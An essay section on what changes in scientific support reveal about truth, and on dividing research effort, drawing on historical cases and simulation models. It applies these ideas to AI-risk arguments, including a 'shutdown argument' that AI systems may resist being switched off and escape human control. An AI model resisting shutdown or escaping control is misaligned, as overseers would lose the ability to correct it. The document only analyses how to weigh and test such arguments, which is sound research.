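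After the scientist's death, former collaborators published 20.7% less in the field, relative to the comparison fields, and everyone else published 8.6% more. Most of the additional work came from people who had done little or nothing in the field before. It was also unusually influential, since outsiders published 38% more papers that ranked in the top 1% by citations.

Few of the dead scientists had been in a position to keep rivals out. In their last five years, only three of the 452 had sat on the panels that review public grant applications, and another three had edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge a famous figure. If so, an alternative view can have few supporters because of who leads the field, and it can gain supporters even if the evidence hasn't changed.

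The findings support only part of Planck's claim. The newcomers brought new ideas but mostly did not overturn what the field believed, and their high citation counts don't show that they were right. Azoulay and colleagues also mention earlier studies that found little evidence that established scientists accept revolutionary theories more slowly than novices.

### Continental drift

In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass and then drifted apart. The coasts of Africa and South America fit together, and the same fossils and rock formations occur on both sides of the Atlantic. Most geologists explained the fossils by land bridges that had since sunk.

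Geologists had good reasons to doubt Wegener's theory of continental drift. Earthquake waves showed that the Earth's mantle behaves like a solid, and the forces he suggested were far too weak to push continents through it. He also trusted measurements indicating that Greenland was moving west by several metres a year, when continents move only centimetres a year.

It was therefore reasonable to doubt the mechanism, but not to reject drift confidently. The theory of sunken land bridges also had a serious problem, because continental rock is too light to sink into the ocean floor. Alexander du Toit, a South African geologist who had compared the rocks on both sides of the South Atlantic, became one of Wegener's strongest supporters, while most American geologists remained hostile.

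New kinds of evidence changed geologists' minds. Rocks can preserve the direction of the Earth's magnetic field when they formed, and in the 1950s physicists found that the records from Europe and North America agreed only if the continents had moved. In 1963 Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews argued that new sea floor forms at ridges in the middle of the oceans and spreads outwards. Since the Earth's magnetic field occasionally reverses, the sea floor should carry matching magnetic stripes on either side of a ridge. Surveys published in 1966 showed these stripes clearly, and studies of earthquakes soon confirmed that the sea floor was moving in the expected directions. By the early 1970s most geologists accepted that continents move.

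Support grew little for about fifty years and then spread to most of the field in under ten. Someone in 1950 could have learned very little from the flat trend, because very slow learning can look the same as no learning, as Bikhchandani and colleagues note. Climate science had a similar delay. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much human carbon dioxide would warm the planet, and Planned Obsolescence dates the scientific consensus to about eighty years later.

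Wegener's critics correctly rejected his proposed mechanism for continental drift, but they were wrong to reject drift itself. As with Kempe's proof, the flaw was a reason to look again at the other evidence, which in this case was quite strong.

### Stomach ulcers

In 1979 the Australian pathologist Robin Warren noticed curved bacteria in samples of inflamed stomach lining. He and a younger doctor, Barry Marshall, later studied 100 patients. In 1984 they reported finding the bacterium, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, in all 13 patients who had an ulcer of the duodenum, the part of the gut just below the stomach. They suggested it might cause ulcers.

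Most specialists blamed ulcers on stomach acid, and drugs that reduced acid did heal them. They also thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to live in, and a 1954 study of more than a thousand stomach samples had found none. Even if bacteria were present, they might have been growing in tissue that something else had damaged. Marshall drank a culture of them in 1984 and developed an inflamed stomach, but not an ulcer.

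The stronger evidence came from trials. Ulcers usually returned when patients stopped taking the acid-reducing drugs. In a trial that Marshall and his colleagues published in 1988, 84% of healed ulcers returned within a year if the bacterium was still there, compared with 21% if it had gone. In an Austrian trial published in 1993, all patients took an acid-reducing drug and half also took antibiotics. Ulcers came back in 8% of those who took the antibiotics and 86% of those who didn't. The next year, an expert panel at the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for ulcer patients who carried the bacterium.

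The majority's doubt was reasonable in 1984 and much less so after 1988. Ten years from the first full report to an official recommendation is not especially slow, because running trials and following patients takes years. The case has inspired simulations of how scientists should share their results.

### Neural networks

A neural network is a program built from many simple connected units. It learns from examples by adjusting the strength of the connections. Support for this approach to AI rose and collapsed twice before it succeeded.

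The first boom followed Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron of 1958, a network with a single layer of adjustable connections. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that such networks cannot do some simple tasks, such as telling whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Networks with more layers can, but there was no widely known way to train them, and Minsky and Papert suspected that work on them would be unproductive.

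Interest returned in 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised a method for training networks with several layers. It faded again in the 1990s because other methods were easier to train and often did at least as well on the small datasets then available. The majority were right about what worked best at the time, but they underestimated how much networks would improve with more data and faster computers. Testing this would have been very expensive.

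By 2012 the test was practical. Hinton and two students entered a neural network in ImageNet, an annual contest to recognise objects in photographs, and trained it on 1.2 million pictures. The network's error rate was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Within about two years nearly all the leading entries used neural networks, and today's language models are neural networks too.

The trend in support was a poor guide throughout. Support rose around 1960, when the networks could do very little, and fell in the 1990s, not long before the approach's greatest success. The minority also had an advantage that Wegener lacked, because they claimed that a method would work eventually. Such a claim has no deadline, so nobody can refute it by showing that the method doesn't work yet.

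### N-rays and cold fusion

In 1903 the respected French physicist Prosper-René Blondlot announced that he had discovered a new form of radiation, which he called N-rays. Physicists had found X-rays, radioactivity and the electron within the previous eight years, so another discovery seemed plausible. About 120 scientists published roughly 300 papers reporting N-rays from most materials and even the human body.

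Most of these researchers detected the rays by judging whether a faintly glowing surface had become brighter. Lord Kelvin and several other leading physicists tried and saw nothing. In 1904 the American physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot's laboratory and secretly removed an essential prism in the dark, but the experimenters still reported seeing the rays. By 1905 nobody outside Nancy, Blondlot's city, believed in them. The 120 scientists had provided little independent evidence, because expecting to see something could mislead them all in the same way.

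Support for cold fusion rose and fell even faster. On 23 March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced in Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion at room temperature, in a jar of heavy water. Their main evidence was that the jar gave off more heat than the electric current seemed able to explain. Within three weeks, laboratories in Texas and Georgia announced supporting results, and about 7,000 chemists gathered in Dallas to hear Pons speak.

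The Georgia group withdrew its claim within days, after finding that heat had disturbed its neutron detector. Fusion on the scale Fleischmann and Pons described should have released enough neutrons to kill anyone nearby, but careful attempts to repeat the experiment at Caltech and elsewhere found neither neutrons nor excess heat. By November, a panel for the US Department of Energy had found the evidence unpersuasive. A few researchers carried on, but in 2019 a team funded by Google reported finding no sign of the effect after several years of work.

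True claims can gain support rapidly, so rapid growth is not in itself a bad sign. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in late 1895, and scientists published about a thousand papers on them the following year. X-rays were real, and scientists could prove it to a sceptic by photographing the bones in the sceptic's hand.

### The amyloid explanation of Alzheimer's disease

Greenberg's citation study concerned beta amyloid in muscle. Many researchers have believed since the early 1990s that Alzheimer's disease begins when the same protein builds up in the brain. They had good reasons. Some families with early Alzheimer's have mutations in the gene for the protein from which beta amyloid forms. People with Down's syndrome carry an extra copy of that gene, and most of them develop the brain changes of Alzheimer's by middle age.

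Companies then spent about twenty years testing drugs against amyloid, and in one trial after another the patients declined as fast as before. Critics complained that enthusiasm for amyloid had left other ideas unfunded. In 2024 Nature retracted an influential 2006 paper about one form of the protein because some of its images showed signs of manipulation, but the case for amyloid had never depended on that paper alone.

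By then some drugs had begun to work, though not very well. In a trial of 1,795 people with early Alzheimer's, lecanemab removed much of the amyloid and slowed decline by 27% over 18 months. The difference was 0.45 points on an 18-point scale, and some doctors doubt that patients would notice it. The drug can also cause swelling and bleeding in the brain. American regulators gave it full approval in 2023 and approved a similar drug, donanemab, a year later.

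The evidence therefore only partly confirms the explanation. Amyloid probably contributes to the disease, since removing it helps a little, but patients keep getting worse after most of it has gone. Treatment may come too late, or amyloid may be only one of several causes. Trials in people who have amyloid but no symptoms are a good way to find out. Someone in 2015 would have been overconfident to accept the explanation because it was popular or to reject it because trials had failed.

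In *Nothing Deceives Like Success*, Louis and Dubova (2026) mention N-rays and amyloid as cases where scientists thought their theories were working better than they were. To study how this happens, they ran 2,301 simulations in which artificial scientists collected data from an invented world, built theories to fit it and copied parts of one another's theories.

In some communities, the scientists preferred to copy the theories that seemed most successful, a habit known as success bias. These communities discarded bad theories efficiently but explored fewer alternatives and missed better ones. The scientists could judge a theory only on data already collected, so a theory could look excellent because nobody had tested it where it would fail. They overestimated their theories more in complicated worlds than in simple ones.

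The simulations can't show that success bias held back research on Alzheimer's. But they do give a reader reason to check whether anyone has tested a very popular theory in cases where its supporters would not expect it to do well.

### The dissenters nobody remembers

People who defend an unpopular view can cite well-known dissenters who turned out to be right, but few people remember the dissenters who were wrong. Suppose that scientists have put forward 1,000 dissenting views, of which 20 were right, and that people remember all 20 but only about ten of the 980 wrong ones. About two thirds of the remembered views would then be right, compared with 2% of all the views. This distortion is called survivorship bias.

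| Dissenting views that are right | Wrong dissenting views that people remember | Share of remembered dissenters who were right |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 67% |
| 2% | 5% | 29% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 33% |
| 10% | 1% | 92% |

Nobody knows the true figures, but a reader judging a living dissenter should start from the left-hand column, because people haven't yet had time to forget that person. An experimental result that is ten times as likely if the dissenter is right as if the dissenter is wrong would then raise the estimate from 2% to 17%.

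Stories about crowds have a similar bias in the other direction. N-rays and cold fusion are famous because they collapsed. An idea that gains supporters quickly and is right, such as the existence of X-rays, becomes part of ordinary science, and nobody cites it as an example of scientists following a crowd. The famous cases therefore make small minorities look more reliable than they are and fast-growing views look less reliable.

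### When the minority is the better guide

A headcount can be evidence for the less popular side. Callander and Hörner (2009) proved in *The wisdom of the minority* that this can happen when some people are much better informed than others and an onlooker sees only how many people chose each option, not the order in which they chose.

A small example shows why. Three researchers decide in turn whether an argument is sound, and each sees only the totals for and against so far. Each has a 20% chance of being an expert who knows the right answer, and is otherwise a novice with no evidence of their own. Novices copy the majority, or toss a coin if the totals are equal, as they are for the first researcher.

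If the first researcher is right, the other two will be right as well, because experts know the answer and novices copy. The three can disagree only if the first was wrong and an expert later broke away. Out of 1,000 such groups, 144 would end with a split of two against one:

| Order of the three choices | Groups | Side that is right |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, wrong, right | 64 | Minority |
| Wrong, right, wrong | 32 | Minority |
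| Wrong, right, right | 48 | Majority |

The minority is right in 96 of the 144 cases, or two thirds. In the largest group of cases, the majority consists of only a bad guess and a copy of it. Someone who saw the order could do even better, because the first person to break away is always an expert.

In this example, the minority is the better guide whenever fewer than half of the researchers are experts. Callander and Hörner also found that a lone dissenter can be the better guide even when most people are well informed.

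The result depends on people having a good reason to disagree. If one in ten of the novices who would otherwise have copied the majority does the opposite on a whim, the minority is right in only 51% of the splits. If two in ten do so, it is right in 46%. The model therefore gives little support to an unpopular view that attracts people because it is unpopular.

In *Wise crowds or wise minorities?*, Brunner and Goeree (2009) tested the prediction in an experiment that gave each participant a small chance of being told the right answer. People who could see the full sequence of choices followed the person just before them, as the theory predicts. Those who saw only totals tended to follow the majority, although in theory they should have followed the minority. They may have reasoned badly, or they may have expected others to make mistakes. The standard models fit the results better when Brunner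 and Goeree allowed for mistakes, especially when they also assumed that participants knew others made them.

For the shutdown argument, the model gives a reason to look at who the 15% are. The minority may well be the better guide if it includes most of the people who have tested how AI systems respond to being switched off, and the other 85% have mostly followed their colleagues. If both sides include people who have done such tests, the model gives no special reason to prefer the smaller one.

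### What separated the successes from the failures

| Idea | How support changed | Most important evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Continental drift | Little growth for about 50 years, then most geologists in under ten | Magnetic stripes on the sea floor |
| Bacterial cause of ulcers | Grew over about ten years | Trials in which antibiotics stopped ulcers returning |
| Neural networks | Two booms and two slumps, then rapid growth after 2012 | A contest in which all the programs faced the same test |
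| N-rays | About 120 scientists, then collapse within two years | Observers who still saw the rays after Wood removed the prism |
| Cold fusion | Grew within weeks and collapsed within months | Failed repetitions and missing neutrons |

How the evidence changed as tests improved is a better sign than the number of supporters or the speed of growth, neither of which distinguishes the three successes from the two failures. The evidence for continental drift, the ulcer bacterium and neural networks became clearer as researchers used better instruments, larger trials and more data. N-rays and the excess heat of cold fusion disappeared when sceptics tested for them more carefully.

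The successes also had support from methods that could not all fail in the same way. Fossils, magnetism and earthquakes all gave evidence that continents move. Support for N-rays depended mainly on people's ability to judge the brightness of a dim surface.

Five famous cases are far too few to establish such a rule. A feature that has nothing to do with truth, and that each idea has a 50% chance of having, would still have a one-in-16 chance of perfectly separating the three successes from the two failures, in one direction or the other. Someone who checked 20 such features, all unrelated to one another, would have a 72% chance of finding at least one that separated them perfectly, so a pattern is easy to find for anyone who already knows the outcomes.

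The better reason to trust these two signs is that they follow from how evidence works. A real effect should usually survive the more careful tests that usually expose an illusion, and agreement between methods that fail in different ways is hard to explain unless the claim is true. The historical cases illustrate these points but add little support of their own.

Researchers can apply both signs to part of the shutdown argument. Groups that use different methods, including sceptical groups, can test whether AI systems with clear goals resist being switched off, and whether the effect grows or shrinks as they remove other explanations. They have no comparable test for the last step, from resistance to catastrophe. Geologists could survey the sea floor and doctors could run a trial, but nobody can safely check in advance whether an AI system would escape human control and cause a disaster.

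## Divide research attention

In 1774 almost every chemist in Europe accepted the phlogiston theory, according to which burning materials release a substance called phlogiston. By 1804 Antoine Lavoisier's new chemistry had replaced it. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagines that a single experiment at noon one day in 1787 lowered the probability of the phlogiston theory from 0.51 to 0.49. If every chemist had worked on whichever theory was more probable, they would all have dropped phlogiston as soon as they heard the result. Each would have had a good reason, but nobody would have been left to study a theory that still had almost an even chance of being true.

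So even after a reader works out how likely each argument is to be sound, they still have to decide how many people should study it.

### Belief and pursuit

In 1977, the philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory from pursuing it. *Rationally warranted promise* (Duerr and Fischer, 2025) explains that people who accept a theory are prepared to treat it as true, while people who pursue it make it more precise, apply it to new areas and test its consequences, whether or not they believe it. According to *Theory Pursuit* (Whitt, 1990), many nineteenth-century chemists used atomic theory in their research but were reluctant to accept it.

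The two attitudes call for different reasons. An analogy is weak evidence for a theory, but it can be a good reason to test one. Whether a test is worthwhile also depends on the resources it requires. The American philosopher Charles Peirce complained that new hypotheses "inundate us in an overwhelming flood", while checking each one takes time, energy and money. Duerr and Fischer recommend weighing what a project might reveal, and how likely it is to succeed, against the resources it will use. Some projects are worthwhile whatever the result. Before physicists found the Higgs boson in 2012, they expected to learn a great deal from the Large Hadron Collider whether they detected the particle or ruled it out.

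Laudan also proposed that it is rational to pursue a research tradition that is getting better at solving problems faster than any of its rivals, a rule von Eckardt (1990) criticises in *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality*. The rule relies on a trend in solved problems rather than in support, and a tradition can gain adherents without solving more problems. Kitcher's example of the chemists suggests a difficulty with the rule, because if everyone followed it, they would all end up working on the same tradition.

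Kitcher doesn't think the distinction between belief and pursuit removes the puzzle by itself. Someone who wants to hold true beliefs has little reason to spend years on a theory that is probably false. Doing so makes sense only for someone who wants the whole community to find the truth and is willing to take an unpromising part of the work. Kitcher's example is Alexander du Toit, who kept developing the theory of continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s. Even if the geophysical objections made drift implausible, geology was better off with a few people working on it than with none.

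### Kitcher's model

To find the best division, Kitcher needs a formula for how a line of research responds to more people. In the simpler of his two versions, n researchers succeed with probability

p × (1 − e^(−kn))

where p is the chance of success with unlimited researchers, e is about 2.718, and k measures how much difference each person makes. Each new researcher adds less than the one before.

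Suppose that a field has 100 researchers to divide between two rival lines of research, which have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 of being right. There is a 0.2 chance that neither is right, and k is 0.05 for both. One researcher on a correct line has about a 5% chance of success, 20 have a 63% chance, and 60 have a 95% chance.

| Researchers on the likelier line | Researchers on the less likely line | Chance that the field succeeds |
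|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 60% |
| 75 | 25 | 73% |
| 61 | 39 | 74% |
| 50 | 50 | 73% |
| 0 | 100 | 20% |

The best split of the 100 researchers is about 61 on the likelier line and 39 on the other. When everyone is on the likelier line, the hundredth person adds only 0.02 percentage points to the chance of success, because the other 99 have already done nearly everything useful. The first person to move to the other line would add about one percentage point. Moving more people improves the overall chance of success until an extra researcher would add about 0.14 points on either line.

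With N researchers in total, Kitcher's formula for the best number on the likelier line can be written as

N/2 + ln(p₁/p₂) / 2k

where ln is the natural logarithm and p₁ and p₂ are the two probabilities. In the example this is 50 + 11. The likelier line should therefore have 22 more people than its rival, and this lead stays the same however large the field becomes. The first 22 researchers should all join the likelier line, and later arrivals should divide evenly. In a field of 1,000, the best split would be 511 to 489.

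So the number of people working on a line of research is a poor guide to how likely it is to be right. In the well-run field of 100 researchers, 39% study a line with a 20% chance of being right.

Kitcher assumes that everyone knows the probabilities. In practice nobody does, but dividing the work also protects against getting them wrong. If the true probabilities were reversed, a split of 61 to 39 would still succeed 71% of the time, while putting everyone on the supposedly likelier line would succeed 20% of the time. He also assumes that the two lines cannot both succeed. If they could succeed independently and one success were enough, the best split would be about 68 to 32, because the less likely line would sometimes succeed when the other had too.

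A field should sometimes concentrate on one theory. Kitcher gives an example with two theories, one of which must be true. If everyone commits to one theory now, the field gains one unit of value if that theory is true and loses one if it is false. If researchers divide, they gain nothing unless they settle the question, and even then they gain less than one unit because some of them worked on the false theory. Suppose settling the question is worth 0.6 and a true theory has a 50% chance of overcoming its current problems. Dividing is then worth 0.3. Committing to a theory with a 55% chance of being true is worth 0.1, while committing to one with an 80% chance is worth 0.6. On these figures, the field should divide only while the likelier theory has less than a 65% chance of being true.

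### When the stakes or the difficulty differ

Suppose each line concerns a different danger, and success would prevent the harm. The field should then multiply each line's probability by the size of the harm. If the less likely danger is three times as bad, its product is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, the same as the other line's, so the two lines should get equal numbers of researchers. This calculation adds up the harm researchers can expect to prevent, so it works even if both dangers are real.

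Difficulty has a less obvious effect. The next table starts from the same example and changes one thing at a time.

| What changes | Likelier line | Less likely line |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61 | 39 |
| The less likely danger is 3 times as bad | 50 | 50 |
| The less likely danger is 10 times as bad | 38 | 62 |
| k on the less likely line falls from 0.05 to 0.02 | 57 | 43 |
| k on the less likely line falls to 0.005 | 71 | 29 |
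| k on the less likely line falls to 0.001 | 100 | 0 |
| k on the likelier line falls to 0.02 | 74 | 26 |

A line of research that is somewhat harder to advance should get more people, because its easy discoveries take longer to run out. But if it is extremely hard, nobody should work on it, because even a large group would achieve almost nothing. Difficulty can therefore be a reason to join or to stay away, and researchers can tell which by looking at how much the last few researchers achieved.

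### Rewards for being first

Nobody assigns scientists to problems as the model requires. Kitcher asks whether ambition could distribute them instead. Suppose that whoever solves the problem wins a prize, and that everyone on the successful line has an equal chance of winning it. With all 100 researchers on the likelier line, each has a 0.6% chance of the prize. Someone who switched alone would have a chance of almost 1%, so researchers have a selfish reason to switch.

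In the example, researchers stop moving when they are split 85 to 15, which gives the field a 70% chance of success. That is higher than the 60% chance if everyone worked on the likelier line, but lower than 74%. Too many researchers stay on the popular line because each considers their own share of its prospects, most of which would otherwise go to colleagues, and ignores how little they add to the line's chance of success.

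Ambition can completely fail to divide researchers between two lines of work when a line needs a critical mass. In Kitcher's other version of the model, progress is slow until enough people have joined, then fast, then slow again. Suppose a line needs 20 people to reach its full chance of success. The field would then succeed 80% of the time under any split with at least 20 people on each line. But if everyone starts on the likelier line, one person who leaves has only about a 0.15% chance of the prize, so nobody leaves. If ten people left together, each would have a 1% chance. Kitcher concludes that a laboratory director who can move a whole team may help a field try neglected ideas. But if a line needed all 100 people to reach its full chance, everyone should work on the likelier one.

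Science has a reward of this kind, because scientists give the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first and very little to those who were about to make it. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, argues that this rule helps to distribute researchers among programmes in a way that benefits society. A second discovery adds little, so there is little reason to reward it. And because a latecomer to a crowded problem will probably not be the first to solve it, the rule gives ambitious people a reason to work on something else.

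Kevin Zollman objected in 2018 that both accounts rely on a narrow idea of caring about truth. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises his objection, Kitcher and Strevens assume that truth-seekers want to find the truth themselves, but people who only want somebody to find it need no prize. They would move from the crowded line to the empty one because they could add one point there instead of 0.02.

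Rewarding speed also has drawbacks. According to studies listed in the encyclopedia, the priority rule discourages scientists from repeating one another's experiments and encourages quick, careless work. Checking other people's reasoning is badly needed in a field that examines arguments, but under this rule the person who confirms that a step works gets almost no credit.

### Can researchers share too much?

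A field can also lose its variety because everyone sees the same disappointing results. Zollman (2007), in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, describes four medical researchers who put the probability that a new treatment is better than the old one at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Each uses the treatment they think is better, so only two of them test the new one. The new treatment is better, but both tests come out slightly against it, which has a 16% chance of happening. When all four learn both results, their probabilities fall to 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. They all use the old treatment from then on, so they never collect the evidence that would correct the mistake.

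If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, she would still have been at 0.56 and would have run another test.

Zollman simulated groups of up to about a dozen researchers and varied who could see whose results. Groups in a ring, where each person saw only two neighbours' results, found the better treatment more often than groups in which everyone saw all the results, but they took much longer. When results for the new treatment were disappointing, about four times as many people switched in a highly connected group of six as in a sparsely connected one.

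Zollman's researchers compared treatments that worked 50% and 50.1% of the time. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reports results for many other values. With ten researchers who each ran 1,000 trials per round, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points when the better treatment worked 51% of the time, and vanished at 52.5%. The ring also helped larger groups less. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the ring always reached the truth and the fully connected group did so 99.1% of the time. But the ring took an average of 1,977 rounds, compared with 20 for the fully connected group.

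The benefit therefore appears only when the problem is hard because there are few researchers, small batches of data and little difference between the options. Much research on AI risk may fit that description, but Rosenstock and colleagues point out that there are better remedies than hiding evidence. Some researchers can keep investigating an option that currently looks worse, and the field can demand more data before it drops anything. Zollman's researchers get stuck because they test only the treatment they believe is better. If some of them were willing to test one they thought was worse, they could share every result and still keep someone working on the new treatment.

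### When researchers want to fit in

Sharing evidence helps less if people also want to do what their colleagues do. Weatherall and O'Connor added this wish to Zollman's kind of model and simulated groups of ten researchers choosing between options that worked 50% and 55% of the time. Groups with no wish to conform settled on the better option in 96% of simulations. Groups with a fairly strong wish to conform did so in 55%, and unanimously chose the worse option in 44%.

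A field's unanimity is weaker evidence when its members want to conform. When nobody conforms, a choice shared by the whole group has a likelihood ratio of 24 (96 divided by 4) and would raise a reader's confidence in that option from 20% to 86%. With the strong wish to conform, the ratio is 1.25 and the same unanimity would raise it from 20% to only 24%.

Conformity did more harm when groups had more options. With five options, strongly conforming groups found the best one 19% of the time, about the same as chance, while groups with no wish to conform found it more than 88% of the time. Conformity is therefore a greater danger to a field with a dozen competing arguments than to a field with two.

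Conformity did less damage when the better option was much better, because people then had more to lose by following the group. Weatherall and O'Connor compare this with the Vienna doctors who refused to adopt Ignaz Semmelweis's handwashing in the 1840s, although deaths in his clinic had fallen sharply. The doctors themselves were not in danger. Researchers who follow their colleagues in pursuing a weak argument rarely suffer for it either, since it may be decades before anyone can show that they chose badly.

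### Copying whatever looks successful

Success bias, the preference for whichever theory seems most successful, sounds much more sensible than conformity. Louis and Dubova measured its benefits and drawbacks in 2,301 simulations, published in April 2026.

Each invented world had between three and eight variables, with patterns in some patches and noise everywhere else. Between 20 and 200 artificial scientists carried out 2,500 experiments over 300 rounds. Each scientist's theory was a small neural network that predicted the results. Louis and Dubova varied how strongly the scientists preferred to copy the theories with the highest perceived quality, meaning those that best fitted the collected data. They measured a theory's actual quality by how well it predicted points from the same world that the scientists never saw.

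Theories looked better than they were even in communities where nobody copied anyone. With limited data, a flexible theory can fit the noise along with the pattern. Strong success bias widened the gap between perceived and actual quality.

| Quality of theories | Correlation with the strength of success bias |
|---|---|
| Average perceived quality | +0.17 |
| Average actual quality | −0.05 |
| Actual quality of the worst quarter | +0.36 |
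| Actual quality of the best quarter | −0.57 |

The effect on the average theory was tiny compared with the effects at the extremes. Louis and Dubova measured how much the search had narrowed by comparing the predictions of scientists who studied the same part of the world. These predictions were typically about four times as far apart in the communities with the weakest success bias as in those with the strongest.

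Better judgement about which theories to copy helped mostly with the worst theories. Even when scientists with strong success bias were good at recognising quality, the best quarter of their theories had a typical error of 88%, compared with 68% in communities without the bias. They had identified the best theory available, then stopped producing alternatives that might have beaten it.

Louis and Dubova also had a computer search for the social habits that would make a community's theories look as good as possible. The search settled on strong success bias and the most flexible theories. Compared with randomly chosen communities, the resulting communities ranked at the 81st percentile for perceived quality but the 32nd for actual quality. Influence in them was about as unequal as citations are in five real sciences. This resemblance is weak evidence that real scientists behave this way, because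 citations can be unequal for many other reasons. For example, older papers have had longer to collect them.

Whether success bias is harmful depends on what a field needs. If one excellent theory would make up for a hundred bad ones, as in the search for an explanation, losing the best theories matters most. If people are about to act on whatever theory they have, removing the worst may matter more. A researcher looking for new arguments about a danger should therefore worry more about success bias than a regulator who must choose among existing arguments.

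### How far the simulations apply

Small changes to these models can reverse the advice. Zollman found that less communication helps, but when he and Erich Kummerfeld simulated researchers who often tried the option they thought worse, groups that shared everything did better. Connected groups also did better in a simulation in which some members tried to mislead the rest. To apply any of these results, you would have to know which model a real field resembles, and Rosenstock and colleagues say nobody has a good sense of that. They treat the models as accounts of what might happen, which can suggest what to look for.

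Louis and Dubova are similarly cautious. In each of their simulations, every scientist had the same social habits and could hold only one theory at a time. A group that mixed copiers and loners might do better than a group made up of only one type, and other kinds of simulated world might give different results.

In all the models that Rosenstock and colleagues discuss, a community does better if it keeps a variety of views for a while before settling on one. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Zollman, Rosenstock and colleagues, and Weatherall and O'Connor all built on the same 1998 model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. Evidence from outside the simulations is more valuable. In a 2008 experiment with human participants searching for high rewards, less connected groups seemed to do better on the more difficult searches. Azoulay and colleagues found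 that when eminent life scientists died, outsiders brought new ideas into those scientists' fields, which suggests that real fields can have too little variety.

The case for dividing the work depends much less on such details. It requires only that the favoured line of research might be wrong and that each extra researcher eventually adds less than the one before.

### When numbers are a guide to attention

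A change in support for an argument can affect both how likely the argument is to be right and how many people are already studying it. An increase often raises both, but a higher chance of being right is a reason for more researchers to study the argument, while having more people on it already is a reason for fewer to join.

In the same field of 100, 39 people work on the less likely line. If support for this line grows, and the growth has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, as in the first worked example, its probability rises from 20% to 27% and its rival's falls from 60% to 55%. The best split is then 57 people on the rival line and 43 on this one, so this line should gain four researchers. If the growth has already brought in ten, the next newcomer should work on the rival line, even though the growth was real evidence for the less likely line.

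The number of people who switch is a much better guide when they are informed, independent and responding to something new. Suppose five researchers from separate groups each repeat a new experiment and then take up the less likely line, and each decision has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Together they would raise the line's probability to 65%, and its best share would rise by 20 researchers, from 39 to 59. If all five had instead copied one other researcher, its best share would rise by only four.

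New methods can also attract researchers, as they did to neural networks after 2012. Such growth may show that progress has become easier, which matters when deciding what to work on, even if the argument is just as likely to be sound as before. The newcomers should be able to name a question they can answer now but couldn't before.

When researchers leave a line, the value of adding someone new also depends on why they left. Suppose that 29 of the 39 researchers leave because a grant has ended. The line is as likely to be right as before, and the next person to join would add about 0.6 percentage points to the field's chance of success, four times as much as before the departures. But if the same 29 left because someone found a serious flaw, and the line's probability of being right is now 2%, the next person would add only 0.06 points.

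The most likely argument can therefore be a poor choice for one more researcher. If 80 people work on a line with a 60% chance and 20 work on a line with a 20% chance, a newcomer would add about 0.05 points by joining the first and 0.36 by joining the second. Nobody knows k in a real field, but a newcomer can estimate it roughly by asking what the last five people to join found. If they mostly repeated work that others had already checked, a sixth is unlikely to add much, however sound the argument is.

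## A worked division of attention among AI risk arguments

Someone who funds research on AI risk has to choose among far more than two lines of work. In 2024 Katja Grace and Nathan Young published AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*, which sets out ten arguments with their premises and the main objections to them. In brief:

1. **Competent non-aligned agents:** people build capable AI systems whose goals conflict with human welfare, and the systems gain control of the future.
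2. **Second species:** humans dominate other animals through superior abilities, so AI with superior abilities will dominate humans.
3. **Loss of control via inferiority:** AI becomes so much better at making decisions that people hand most of them over.
4. **Loss of control via speed:** AI makes events move too fast for people to make meaningful choices.
5. **Human non-alignment:** AI gives some people the power to create a future that most others would find catastrophic.
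6. **Catastrophic tools:** AI speeds up the invention and spread of other technologies that could destroy humanity.
7. **Powerful black boxes:** nobody understands how AI systems work inside, so powerful ones may do enormous unintended harm.
8. **Multi-agent dynamics:** AI intensifies competition, which can produce results that none of the competitors wants.
9. **Large impacts:** AI will change the world greatly, and great changes tend to bring great risks.
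10. **Expert opinion:** the people best placed to judge often give extinction or a similar disaster a substantial probability.

The shutdown argument is a version of the first.

AI Impacts warns that the arguments often share scenarios or evidence. *Ten counter-arguments that AI is (not) an existential risk (for now)*, a reply by an AI researcher, calls the third argument a "rehash" of the second and treats the sixth, eighth and ninth as versions of one idea, that AI multiplies whatever people already do. Counting overlapping arguments as separate overstates the chance that at least one is sound. If nine independent arguments each had a 10% chance of being sound, there would be a 61% chance that at least one was. If the nine were really versions of three independent arguments, the chance would be 27%.

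The tenth argument, from expert opinion, has a different problem, because the experts it counts as evidence include some whom it persuaded. Suppose ten researchers in a field of 100 accept the danger after examining other arguments, and 20 colleagues then accept it because those ten do. The next survey finds 30 worried experts, which makes the argument look three times as strong, although nobody has examined anything new.

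### What persuades people

Grace and Young also published the list as AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, with polls on whether readers found each argument compelling. In a similar vote on an online forum, the argument from expert opinion was in last place when a surprised reader asked why people disliked it. Others replied that it is of little use to anyone who can follow the experts' reasons, and that AI experts had forecast AI badly. Another reader was worried about AI but thought none of the ten arguments explained why, and a poll limited to listed arguments can't show what persuaded that reader.

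Grace and Young then tried the arguments on about 570 Americans in four small polls, with 500 in the main one. Each participant estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment. They then read one argument, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the probability again. In the main poll, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. The average increase was about 1.3%.

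How Grace and Young presented the question affected people's answers at least as much as the argument did. In the first poll they listed objections under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while seven raised them. People who chose a range by pressing a button gave much lower probabilities than people who used a slider or typed a number. Slider users changed their answers more often, perhaps because it is hard to select the same point twice.

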